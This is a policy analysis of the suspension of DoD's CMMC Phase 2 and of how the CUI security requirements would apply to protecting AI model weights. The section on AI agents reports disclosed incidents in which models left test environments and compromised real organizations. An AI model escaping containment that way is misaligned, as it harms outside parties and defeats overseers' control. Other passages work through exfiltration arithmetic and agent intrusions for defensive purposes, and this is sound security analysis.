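The argument about existing contracts seems weaker than they suggest. Phase 2 had not started, so any C3PAO requirement in a contract was there because DoD had chosen to include it early. Removing it looks much like another use of the same discretion. Their objection to the waiver ban, which they call the "cleanest" defect, is stronger, because the regulation lets senior officials decide waivers case by case and the memorandum forbids them to. The ban has little practical effect, though, since DoD has suspended the assessments that companies most wanted to avoid.

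Even a successful lawsuit might not restart Phase 2. McLaughlin and Rishikof note that recent Supreme Court decisions make it easier to sue an agency but may limit relief to the companies that brought the case. DoD could also remove most of the legal problem by amending the regulations properly after its review.

### DoD's reasons

Davies wrote in her memorandum that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with DoD's need to expand its supply base quickly. Duffey cited CMMC's "paralyzing costs." CSIS reports that Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration (SBA), called the program an "untenable barrier." DoD also argued that about 100 assessors could not certify roughly 100,000 companies, but McLaughlin and Rishikof calculate that the assessors had spare capacity through June.

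The department's main fear was that suppliers would leave. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that government research suggested the requirements would drive many businesses out of defense work. That is a forecast, but Ramish and Prince report that the defense industry, and small businesses' share in it, has already contracted significantly over the past 15 years. CMMC cannot explain most of that decline, because its requirements first appeared in contracts in November 2025. Still, after losing suppliers for that long, the department has good reason to worry about giving the remaining ones another expense.

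The chief information officer's office gave assessors different reasons through the Cyber AB at a meeting that week. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security vendor Hive Systems, describes five complaints about the program, including that CUI is poorly defined, the standards are outdated, and CMMC focuses too much on compliance. DoD is responsible for much of this, because its offices decide which documents to mark as CUI and it still enforces a version of SP 800-171 that NIST replaced in 2024.

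McLaughlin and Rishikof object that neither memorandum mentions China, Russia, espionage or the theft of military technology. In their view, DoD weighed the cost of compliance but not the damage from a breach. CSIS similarly argues that a stolen weapons drawing does the same damage however small the supplier that lost it. *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), by a former DoD chief information officer, also opposes loosening the standard.

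### What the cost estimates include

Much of the argument about cost arises because people count different expenses. A small company has to pay for its security, for evidence that the security works, and for the assessor. DoD's estimates leave out the cost of the security itself, while the SBA's include it.

**Estimated costs for a small company at Level 2**

| Estimate | Made by | What it includes |
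|---|---|---|
| About $31,000 | DoD | The C3PAO's fee |
| About $102,000 | DoD | The fee, the company's preparation, documentation and staff time, and an affirmation |
| About $388,600 | SBA | Total compliance cost for a company that may assess itself |
| About $593,800 | SBA | Total compliance cost for a company that needs a C3PAO |

DoD puts the cost of an outside assessment at $104,670 to $117,768, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. The lower figure is slightly above the $102,000 that CSIS cites, probably because it includes the cost of the affirmations in the second and third years.

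DoD deliberately left security spending out of its estimate of CMMC's costs. Contractors with CUI had been required to meet SP 800-171 since 2017, so the department did not treat that spending as a result of CMMC, a position that DoD CIO's *CMMC FAQs* stated explicitly before the rollout. However, the SBA's much larger estimate was one of the reasons for the suspension in July 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). DoD had in effect started to count costs against CMMC that it had previously told contractors were not CMMC costs.

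Defenders of the program point out that, by the SBA's own figures, a company that assesses itself still has to spend about $388,600, or 65 percent of the larger total. The suspension does not reduce that sum, because DFARS 7012 and SP 800-171 still apply. The assessor's fee is only about 5 percent of the larger total, and DoD's entire $102,000 is about 17 percent.

The two agencies' figures don't fit together well. The SBA's two totals differ by $205,200, twice what DoD expects an outside assessment to cost. The SBA may have assumed that companies prepare more thoroughly when an outsider will assess them, or it may have counted a longer period. The defenders have shown that the assessment is the smaller part of the total cost, but they haven't shown that it is cheap, because $205,200 is a lot of money for a machine shop with a dozen employees.

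They also assume that companies were going to pay the larger part. A company that has put off multifactor authentication and encryption for years, while reporting a good score, has avoided spending much of the $388,600. An assessor would force it to spend that money, so Phase 2 could cost it close to the SBA's full estimate, even though it was already legally required to spend most of that amount. A company that meets all 110 requirements saves only the cost of the assessment when DoD suspends Phase 2, so the largest savings go to companies that were not complying.

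New suppliers are a harder case because, having never worked for DoD, they did not ignore its requirements in 2017. CSIS points out that they may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before they can bid, while established contractors already have compliant networks. Industry had asked DoD to state that the cost of repeat assessments would be reimbursable, but DoD declined. Companies with cost-reimbursement contracts may still be able to charge some of the expense to the government, but those with fixed-price contracts have to include it in their bids and recover it only if they win.

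The suspension removes only part of this barrier to entry, because a newcomer still has to meet SP 800-171 before it can truthfully claim Level 2 status.

### The responses to DoD's request

DoD issued a request for information together with the memoranda and took responses until August 14. It wanted to use them to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on small, medium and non-traditional companies, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. Ramish and Prince report that the department's questions included which security controls meaningfully reduce risk and how self-attestation might anchor a new framework. The department had largely chosen a direction before it received any responses, because Davies had already charged its new CMMC Reform Task Force with recommending a replacement for "prohibitive, third-party compliance models."

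Many respondents had a stake in the outcome. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, defended private certification but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. In *Reforming CMMC RFI*, Redspin, which sells CMMC preparation and assessment support, praised the pause and agreed that the existing model does not scale to more than 100,000 companies. That is somewhat surprising, although contractors that assess themselves may still buy its advice. Universities wanted more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's compliance experts, according to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026). *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal 2025.

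#### Two counts

On September 9, Davies said that DoD had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents favored pausing Phase 2 and seeking some reform. She also said that people, not AI, were reading all of the responses (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

Internal DoD summaries covered fewer responses, 997 in total, including 509 from defense contractors, according to an October 26 Federal News Network investigation described in Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Hive Systems doesn't explain the difference of at least 100. The summaries may have left out duplicates or late submissions, or staff may have written them before reading every response. Davies may also have counted some joint submissions differently, since she said several responses came from groups.

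Contractors sent only about half of the 997 responses, so the majority that Davies cited may not have included most contractors. Her description also combines two opinions. A company could want DoD to fix its CUI markings without wanting it to stop outside assessment, and it is not clear how DoD would have counted such a company.

#### Whether the responses support DoD's reasons

Federal News Network concluded from its investigation that the responses undermined DoD's reasons for the pause. According to Hive Systems, respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation, and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about the cost of outside assessment.

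Licenses and specialized systems are costs of meeting SP 800-171, and companies with CUI still have to pay them during the suspension. Documentation is partly a cost of being assessed, but a company also needs a security plan and records to assess itself honestly. This evidence supports the defenders' claim that most of the burden comes from the underlying requirements. It does not prove that assessment costs are unimportant, because Hive Systems does not report how many respondents raised each complaint. A company that could barely afford to secure its network might not be able to pay another $102,000 for an assessment.

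DoD's chief information officer's office has since acknowledged the problem with CUI, writing in a LinkedIn post that Harper quotes that "inconsistent" marking had created "operational friction." Stakeholders wanted DoD's program offices to mark documents properly, down to individual paragraphs, and to publish clear guidance on common types of data. Better marking could save contractors a lot of money, and DoD could do it with or without outside assessors.

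### Whether compliance improves security

Davies said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security." She criticized CMMC for checking companies at a single point in time even though threats change constantly, and wants continuous checks instead. She also complained that CMMC does nothing to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack, because it deals only with data.

Her point about factories is largely right, since SP 800-171 mostly protects confidentiality. A company could pass its assessment and then lose a month of production to ransomware. But this is a reason to add requirements, which would raise the costs that DoD wants to lower.

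The criticism of single checks is a less convincing reason for the suspension, because a Level 2 self-assessment is also a single check, repeated every three years like an outside one. DoD has paused the more reliable kind of check and has not yet replaced it with a continuous one. For now, it has to rely more on government-led assessments and contractors' fear of a fraud case.

Cybersecurity specialists also disagree about whether DoD should keep the certification model or put more weight on security outcomes, according to MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future*. DoD ultimately cares about outcomes, but they are difficult to write into a contract because the absence of a known breach is weak evidence that a contractor is secure.

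The obvious test would be whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches than similar companies without a certificate. Davies gave no figures for this comparison in the remarks that Harper reports, and neither CSIS nor McLaughlin and Rishikof cite any. McLaughlin and Rishikof say that CUI "bled" to adversaries because contractors claimed controls they had not put in place, but do not link particular thefts to particular false claims. They also say they are not predicting that the suspension will cause a specific breach.

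DoD is better placed than anyone to make the comparison. It receives contractors' incident reports under DFARS 7012 and has a record of which companies hold certificates. It would have to interpret the results carefully:

- Companies that volunteered for early certification probably had better security to begin with.
- Certified companies may report more incidents because they keep better logs and notice more intrusions.
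- Foreign intelligence services pick their targets, so a certified company working on missiles may face far more attacks than an uncertified one making office furniture.

A fair comparison would match companies by size and type of work. Ideally, investigators would also look for intrusions that the companies had missed. A simpler study could follow the same companies before and after certification.

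Without such a study, the case for outside assessment depends on two pieces of indirect evidence. First, government auditors and DIBCAC repeatedly found that contractors lacked basic protections they were supposed to have, and some companies' scores were wrong by hundreds of points. Second, the missing protections, such as multifactor authentication, help against ordinary attacks. This evidence makes it likely that honest compliance reduces breaches, at least by less skilled attackers. It does not show how large the reduction is, or whether it is worth $102,000 per company.

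### The task force's options

The task force first met on July 16. Davies said it would have about 15 days after the 60-day review to compile the feedback and its recommendations, and she hoped to publish a report shortly afterward, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). On that timetable, the report would come out in late September or October. She said the recommendations could range from "an overhaul to small tweaks."

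On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the main ones are for DoD to give assessors more consistent guidance, mark CUI better, and explain more clearly which systems a company has to protect. These changes would leave CMMC's basic design unchanged, and hardly anyone would object to them.

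Other options would take longer and involve harder choices:

- **Credit for other certifications.** A company that has already passed an assessment under another cybersecurity framework would not have to prove the same things again. This could save real money, but only where the other assessment covered the same systems and was at least as strict. DoD would have to compare each framework with the 110 requirements.
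- **New deadlines for fixing gaps.** If DoD allowed more than 180 days, small companies could spread out their spending. If it allowed much more, it would drift back toward the old system of open-ended plans.
- **A move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171.** This would answer the complaint about outdated standards and match the proposed rule for civilian contracts. But assessors would have about a third more statements to check, so assessments could become longer and more expensive.
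- **A narrower restart of Phase 2.** DoD would require outside assessment from fewer companies, presumably those with the most sensitive work.

The narrower restart fits the evidence best. It would use the limited supply of assessors where a theft would do the most harm and spare many small suppliers the expense of an assessment. Deciding who belongs in the smaller group would be difficult, and DoD's earlier plan to divide Level 2 in a similar way proved unworkable. The department would also need to stop large contractors from demanding certificates from every supplier as a precaution, or the group would soon grow again.

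DoD had not approved any of these options or set a new date for Phase 2 as of October 30, according to Hive Systems.

Congress could reduce the burden by paying for part of it. Pillsbury reports that a provision proposed before the suspension, as part of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, would have created a $50 million grant program for small and non-traditional contractors. At DoD's estimate of $102,000 per assessment, $50 million would pay for about 490 assessments. DoD expected 56,689 small companies to need one eventually, and a single round for all of them would cost about $5.8 billion. If the grants paid the full cost of compliance, as estimated by the SBA, they would cover about 84 companies.

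CSIS suggests ten-year SBA loans, which companies could repay gradually through their contract prices or the government could forgive if the companies met performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that small manufacturers can use for CMMC. Loans would suit the problem better than a small grant fund, because many companies have trouble finding the money before they win a contract but could recover it afterward. Loans would help less if a company never won a contract.

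## How far the CUI requirements would protect model weights

The CUI requirements have to work for files like the machine shop's bracket drawing, which is small and which several people must open to do their jobs. Strong logins and prompt security updates help protect both drawings and model weights. But a frontier model's weights are enormous, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly. Some of the best defenses for weights rely on one of these two facts, and the CUI requirements make little use of either.

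RAND lists SP 800-171 as a single item in its SL3 benchmark and does not match its own measures to the individual requirements in SP 800-171. It labels its categories with codes from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but that framework is a separate, more general document. The pairings in the following table are therefore a judgment based on the content of each document, and some are debatable.

**CUI requirements and measures for SL2 to SL4**

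| Subject | SP 800-171 | Added by SP 800-172 | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Multifactor authentication | Devices prove their identity to each other before connecting | SL2: physical security keys for anything that touches the weights |
| Security updates | Timely, with no number of days | Nothing comparable | SL2: 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems. SL3: 2 and 7 days for critical updates |
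| Approval by two people | Duties divided among staff | Dual authorization of critical operations | SL3: two people approve sensitive code, and several, including a key executive, approve each full copy of the weights |
| Staff | Screening before access | Enhanced screening, with regular reassessment | SL3: background checks for everyone, extensive screening every six months for people with access |
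| Watching for intruders | Logs, monitoring, incident response | Security operations center, threat hunting | SL2: qualified responders on call at all hours. SL3: automated anomaly detection and at least two dozen security staff |
| Testing | Periodic assessment | Penetration tests | SL2: outside penetration test. SL3: elite outside team with access to code and employee logins. SL4: trial attempts to smuggle out the weights |
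| Number of copies | No limit | Periodic removal of CUI that is no longer needed | SL2: servers only. SL3: a few centrally managed locations |
| Reading the file | Authorized users | Isolated systems | SL3: only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| Data in use | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable | SL4: confidential computing |
| Outbound data | Company decides which flows to permit | Agency specifies secure transfer methods | SL3: output limits on some interfaces. SL4: hardware limits on every connection |

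On the first six subjects, the documents mostly agree on what to do but differ, sometimes greatly, in how strict they are. A lab could meet all 110 requirements of SP 800-171 and still fall short of SL2 because it keeps weights on encrypted laptops, has nobody on call at night and has never paid for an outside penetration test.

SP 800-172 closes much of this gap, but CMMC Level 3 closes less of it. RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for the Level 3 measures, which DoD was still writing when the study came out. RAND describes them as useful against persistent attackers who do not work for a state, but DoD meant them for advanced persistent threats, which usually work for one. DoD then left dual authorization, deception and enhanced screening out of Level 3. RAND asks for versions of all three at SL3, although it notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

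### Protections that suit a very large file

Under SP 800-171, a lab may make any number of copies of its weights if it protects every one. SL3 restricts the weights to a few locations and does not let researchers freely make more copies, because one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server defeats the security of all the others. The nearest equivalent in SP 800-172 is a periodic review of storage to remove CUI that a company no longer needs. This review does not stop anyone from making new copies, and DoD left it out of CMMC Level 3.

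SP 800-171 also lets an authorized user open a protected file and read it. That is how an engineer works with a drawing, but anyone who can read weights can copy them. RAND therefore wants even authorized staff to reach the weights only through a restricted interface, and suggests three kinds:

- **Approved functions.** Users send text to the model and get text back. Researchers who train the model further can send it data and corrections without seeing the weights. The security team has to review each function carefully, because code that reveals a single number could run repeatedly until it has revealed them all.
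- **Free use with limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server releases only a small amount of data.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers work freely on computers with no outside connection, and guards make sure that nobody carries storage devices in or out.

The benchmark allows up to 100 people to use the output-limited interface, 50 to work in the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts wanted far fewer, in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. These interfaces would disrupt research because many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights.

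Output limits work by making a file as large as the weights slow to remove. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might get a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could keep only four of them and would then need to remove just 250 gigabytes, which would take one researcher about 21 years. The study also suggests capping the number of accounts with a quota at around 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove 250 gigabytes in five months, so the lab also needs a limit on their combined output. The study recommends one, for example less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

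At SL4, hardware limits the data leaving through every connection, including those that serve customers. The suggested cap is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 400 tokens per second, far too few for a popular chatbot. If the cap applies to each protected installation separately, the lab could serve more customers by building more installations, but each would need its own copy of the weights. RAND calls for more research on the threshold. Some of its experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

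Confidential computing is designed to protect model weights while they are in use. SP 800-171 requires encryption for stored and transmitted CUI, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to use it, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy the data at that point. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs code the lab has approved. That code can output the model's answer but not the weights or the decryption key. Experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, although in 2024 the versions for AI processors were immature and did not protect against physical tampering.

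An agency could write some of these measures into the blanks in SP 800-172. NIST lets the agency specify the "secure information transfer solutions" that a company must use between security domains, and an output limit could be one of them. The agency could also list copying the weights as an operation that needs dual authorization. But it would have to know what to write, and the values usually chosen for defense contractors would not help much.

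Some CUI requirements would do little to protect model weights. A University of Hawaii table of requirements, for example, includes one for privacy and security notices consistent with the CUI rules. A notice may remind an engineer to handle a drawing properly, but it does not slow down someone copying a model. Neither does marking storage media as CUI or controlling internet phone calls.

Neither NIST document was designed to prevent theft through the model's public interface either. A rival can send a model large numbers of questions and use the answers to train an imitation. The rival is an authorized customer and never touches the weights, so access controls do not help. RAND recommends limiting queries and looking for suspicious patterns in them, but considers defenses specific to AI less reliable than most of the other measures it recommends.

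### Sorting a lab's systems

If a contract required a lab to treat its weights as CUI, a server that loaded the weights only while processing customer requests would still be a CUI asset. DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) counts information in a computer's memory as stored.

**A lab's systems at CMMC Level 2, if weights were CUI**

| System | Likely category | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
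| Training cluster | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
| Inference servers, which run the model for customers | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
| Laptops that could download weights, although company policy forbids it | Contractor risk managed asset | The documentation, plus a limited check if something raises doubts |
| Laptops that only display a remote desktop | Out of scope | Nothing, but the lab must be ready to justify the exclusion |
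| Code repository that also stores access rules or security settings | Security protection asset | The requirements relevant to its security functions |
| Cloud provider that stores or runs the weights | External service provider | Whether the service meets the FedRAMP baseline |
| AI agents | No category of their own | Depends on the machines they use and what they do |

As with the machine shop's office desktops, the laptops' category depends on whether the lab uses a policy or a technical barrier to keep the weights off them.

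The code repository is harder to classify. It might contain no weights, yet software engineers could still use it to change the program that loads the weights on every inference server. A malicious change could make that program send the weights out of the lab. If the repository has no security function and cannot hold the weights, the lab could argue that it is out of scope. RAND treats any code that can access the weights as sensitive and wants at least two people to approve updates to it. At SL4, updates must also wait at least 24 hours, so that other staff have time to notice and block a malicious one.

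The CUI rules would require a cloud provider holding model weights to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, as they do for a technical drawing. RAND's SL3 also requires that the machines holding the weights not be shared with other organizations, although cloud machines commonly are. SL4 calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could provide the necessary isolation.

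#### Thousands of serving machines

The machine shop could shrink its assessment by moving the drawing to one server and two desktops, but a lab cannot do the same with a popular model. If 5,000 machines run the model, all 5,000 are CUI assets. An enclave still keeps the payroll system and the office network out of scope, but it has to include the systems that run the lab's main business.

This is less burdensome if the machines are identical, because the lab can build them all from one approved configuration and describe it once in the security plan. DoD does not require a new assessment when a company adds machines within the existing boundary and follows the same plan, and the annual affirmation can cover them. A significant change to the boundary, such as expanding the network, does require a new assessment, so a lab that keeps opening data centers might need assessments far more often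 than every three years.

Assessors could not examine every machine closely, because the 200 hours that DoD assumed for a larger company would leave at most 2.4 minutes for each of the 5,000 machines. They would have to check a sample and rely on the lab's tools to find machines that differ from the approved configuration. RAND asks for frequent automated comparisons of this kind at SL3, and SP 800-172 has similar requirements. These comparisons would probably protect weights better than another visit from an assessor, because a thief needs only one badly configured machine.

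### AI agents as users

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and fixing a bug. Labs use agents to write code and run experiments, so some agents will work close to the weights.

SP 800-171 already formally applies to AI agents. Its first requirement limits access to authorized users, "processes acting on behalf of authorized users," and devices. The second limits users to the kinds of transactions and functions the company permits. A lab therefore cannot give an agent unrestricted access to its network just because the agent is not an employee.

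*Nist 800-171 R2 task list*, an online copy of the requirements, includes NIST's explanation that the first requirement focuses on account management. Account management works well for a backup program, which does the same thing every night, but an AI agent chooses its own steps and can be misled by text it reads along the way. If the agent runs under a researcher's account with all of the researcher's permissions, an assessor could find the account in order while the agent does things the researcher never intended.

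In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models left test environments and compromised real organizations, The Record reported. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, for leaving the machines connected to the internet. None of the affected organizations had noticed.

An assessor testing the requirement to control the flow of CUI might have found that mistake, because a test file would have reached an outside address. But CMMC defines its scope by where sensitive information is, so the assessor would have had no reason to send a file if the test machines held no weights and were separate from the machines that did. A capable agent can still do damage from a machine that holds no sensitive information.

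A lab would need to go beyond the wording of SP 800-171 to secure AI agents that work near the weights. It could give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the person who started it, and log its actions separately. Dual authorization also has to involve two people, because NIST describes the approvers as qualified individuals who are accountable for the change, which rules out one agent approving another's work. Restricted interfaces and output limits are especially useful because they work the same way whether a person, an agent or an intruder requests the data.

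### What labs say about their own protection

RAND observed in 2024 that labs' safety frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic was more specific when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, announcing more than 100 security controls aimed chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. These two controls resemble SL3 measures, and SP 800-171 requires neither. Anthropic's policy did not require its controls to stop state programs that specifically target the company.

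Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends stronger security for more capable models, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These targets do not describe the protection already in place.

Outsiders have been much less complimentary. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that compared leading labs' security to Swiss cheese and described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. Arnold writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has ways to get at weights, which is an assessment rather than a documented theft. This is compatible with Anthropic's announcement, because a lab could be well protected against criminals and still be vulnerable to a state.

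A lab's description of its own security is much like a contractor's self-assessment, except that a contractor has to score itself against a fixed list of requirements. Without such a list, two labs could both say they protect their weights against criminal groups and mean different things.

### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

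Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some data, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal Slack messages. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

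In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) reported that Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its program for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral benefits if the intrusion looks alarming and Anthropic benefits if it looks minor, but both agree that outsiders got into business systems through third-party software.

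If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights held, as it is meant to in an enclave. Under CMMC, the sales and human resources systems would probably be out of scope, so a lab could suffer this intrusion and keep its certificate.

An IT system that manages passwords or security settings for the enclave is a security protection asset, and the assessor would check it. DoD uses the term "security protection data" for information that could help an attacker get into the protected systems, including passwords, logs and configurations. Employees sometimes paste this data into chat messages. If Slack was outside the enclave but contained a password for the training cluster, the enclave's boundary would have been drawn in the wrong place.

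A foreign intelligence service could use harmless-looking business data to choose whom to bribe or deceive. Pay records and job offers identify people who work on valuable systems and may suggest who is unhappy with their salary, and meeting notes can reveal who has access to what. An enclave keeps the weights off the office network, but the people who can enter the enclave still use that network every day.

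The episode is a weak test of how well Anthropic protects its weights, because neither company's account, as reported, describes a determined attempt to reach them. Cathedral's agents also needed less than 12 hours, whereas a standard state operation, in RAND's classification, involves 100 specialists working for a year. An attacker with that much time could use the same entry point as a first step toward the weights.

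In another case, unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces this to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI companies, and that breach to one at another supplier, LiteLLM. LiteLLM's breach was allegedly due to fake security credentials from the company Delve. Using a model without permission is less damaging than copying its weights, and an enclave around the weights would not prevent such use. But if the allegation about Delve is true, the case also shows the risk of relying on a supplier's paperwork. SL3 requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to have security commensurate with the lab's own.

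### A useful floor or false comfort

The best argument for applying the CUI requirements to labs is that RAND's levels from SL3 up build on them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important. An expensive restricted interface does little good if an attacker can log in as an administrator with a stolen password.

Defense contractors also show that companies can neglect basic security measures for years while claiming to have them. AI labs may do better because they have more money and expertise than a machine shop, and an outside assessor could check whether they do. The assessment would be cheap for a lab, since DoD's highest estimate, $117,768, is about 0.15 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Changing how thousands of machines run would cost far more, though much of that work would be needed to reach SL3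 anyway.

The argument against using these requirements for AI labs is that a certificate could lead officials and investors to believe that weights are safe from attackers the requirements were never meant to stop. Even SP 800-172, which NIST designed for state attackers, relies heavily on limiting the damage after a break-in, which helps little once someone has copied the weights.

Arnold thinks asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state is bound to fail. He proposes three tiers of his own. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights. High-risk models would get near-military protection, with government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a new classification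 system that treats the models as state secrets. The thresholds between tiers would depend on abilities such as strategic planning, which are hard to measure, and he would leave the details to a task force.

His argument is a good reason to go beyond the middle tier but a poor reason to skip it, because a lab that cannot keep track of its accounts or install updates on time is not ready to run a facility that could resist a foreign intelligence service. False comfort would come mostly from people misreading the certificate. Almost everyone would be misled if a lab called itself "secured to defense standards" instead of making the modest, checkable claim that it "meets SP 800-171".

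The requirements could also distract a lab's security staff. An assessor would want evidence for 320 separate statements, and the people who gather it may be the ones who would otherwise build restricted interfaces or install output limits. RAND's experts did not agree on which measures protect weights most, so nobody can rank them with confidence. Still, a lab worried about losing its weights would have good reason to put an output limit ahead of CUI markings and login notices, even though a CMMC assessor would check only for the markings and notices.

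## Whether model weights could legally be designated CUI

Most of a frontier lab's weights do not meet the definition of CUI in the 2016 rule. According to The Government Contractor (2024), a legal periodical, CUI is easier to understand by learning what it excludes. For AI labs, the important exclusion is information that a private organization made for itself and keeps on its own systems.

### Four sets of weights

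As with any other information, a copy of a model's weights can be CUI only if the government, or someone acting for it, made or held the copy and the copy fits a category in the CUI Registry.

**Which weights could be CUI**

| Weights | Made or held by or for the government? | Likely category | CUI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by a lab with its own money | No | None needed, because the weights fail the first test | No |
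| Tuned under a DoD contract or on government data | Yes under the contract; arguable if only the data came from the government | Controlled technical information, if the use is military | Possibly |
| Delivered to an agency | The agency's copy, yes; the lab's copy, no | Proprietary business information | Probably, for the agency's copy |
| Published openly | Only copies that an agency downloads | None | No |

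#### Weights a lab trains for itself

Suppose a lab trains a model with investors' money, mostly on text from the web, and keeps the weights on its own servers. The weights weren't made for an agency, so the exclusion for private information applies. The training text probably included federal regulations and agency reports, but those were already public and carried no CUI controls.

Selling the model to the government does not change this. If DoD staff send questions to the lab's servers, DoD receives answers and never holds the weights. Under the eCFR text of the rule, a company does not act "on behalf of an agency" if it handles federal information only incidentally to providing a product or service.

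DFARS 7012 does not cover commercial weights that no agency restricts, even if a lab uses them to answer DoD's questions under a contract. The clause covers information "used" to perform a contract only if it is controlled technical information or other registry information that already requires protection, and these weights are neither.

#### Weights tuned for the government

Now suppose DoD pays the lab to train the model further to find missile launchers in satellite images. The lab makes the new weights for DoD, so the exclusion no longer applies. If DoD restricts their distribution, they are probably controlled technical information, like the machine shop's bracket drawing.

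Whether the weights could be designated CUI is less clear if an agency only gives the lab some CUI to improve a general chatbot. Restating CUI in a new document counts as re-use, and the rule defines "document" broadly enough to include computer files. Models can memorize passages of their training text and repeat them. But nobody can read the text directly from the weights, and the rule has no test for how much a model must retain before its weights count as re-use. An agency would have good reason to treat the weights as CUI if testers could extract controlled passages from the model, or if nobody had tested whether they could be extracted.

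Even then, the commercial model the lab started from would stay outside the program. If the lab stores its changes in a separate file, called an adapter, it may have to protect only that file and the combined model. If it retrains the whole model, the new copy is CUI but still contains most of what makes the commercial version valuable. The lab could then have one copy in an enclave that meets SP 800-171 and a very similar one on thousands of ordinary servers, which a thief who wanted the model's general abilities would target instead.

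The Department of Defense's *Clarifying Guidance for Marking and Handling Controlled Technical Information* (2021) explains that fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, involves no covered defense information. Designated officials must decide whether a project qualifies as fundamental research before it starts, and they cannot delegate the decision further. They can deny a project that status in rare cases, such as applied research that is very likely to reveal how a military system performs. For other DoD-funded research, the people overseeing the program decide whether the results are CUI. Whether a university can publish a model it tunes for DoD may therefore depend on what officials put in the contract at the start.

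#### Weights delivered to an agency

An agency that wants to run a model on its own network needs a copy of the weights. Once the government possesses that copy, the agency can designate it as CUI because it is the lab's proprietary information. If the agency gives the copy to another contractor, that contractor holds CUI and must protect it under its agreement with the agency. The lab's copy stays outside the CUI program, even if the two files are identical.

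The lab could instead run the model on a system it operates for the agency, doing work the agency might otherwise do itself. The agency's own security standards would then apply rather than SP 800-171.

#### Openly published weights

An agency can download open weights, but it has no legal basis for restricting them. Controlled technical information excludes information lawfully available to the public. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

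The word "lawfully" matters if someone steals weights that are CUI and posts them online. Unauthorized disclosure does not end control, so contractors would still have to protect their copies of a file that anyone could download. If a contractor fine-tunes an open model on DoD drawings, the new weights may be CUI even though the original model is public.

### Finding a category

Weights made for the government, or delivered to it, still need a category. Three in the registry come close.

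**Controlled technical information** is the best fit for military work. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page, it covers technical data and computer software with a military or space application, if controls on access or distribution apply. The category includes both software and data, so lawyers would not need to settle which one weights are. The Department of Defense memorandum also lists data sets and any technical information that someone could adapt to design or operate military equipment. A broad reading would include a general model that can help an engineer design a drone. But these examples only describe what belongs in the category, so they do not remove the exclusion for information that a company made for itself.

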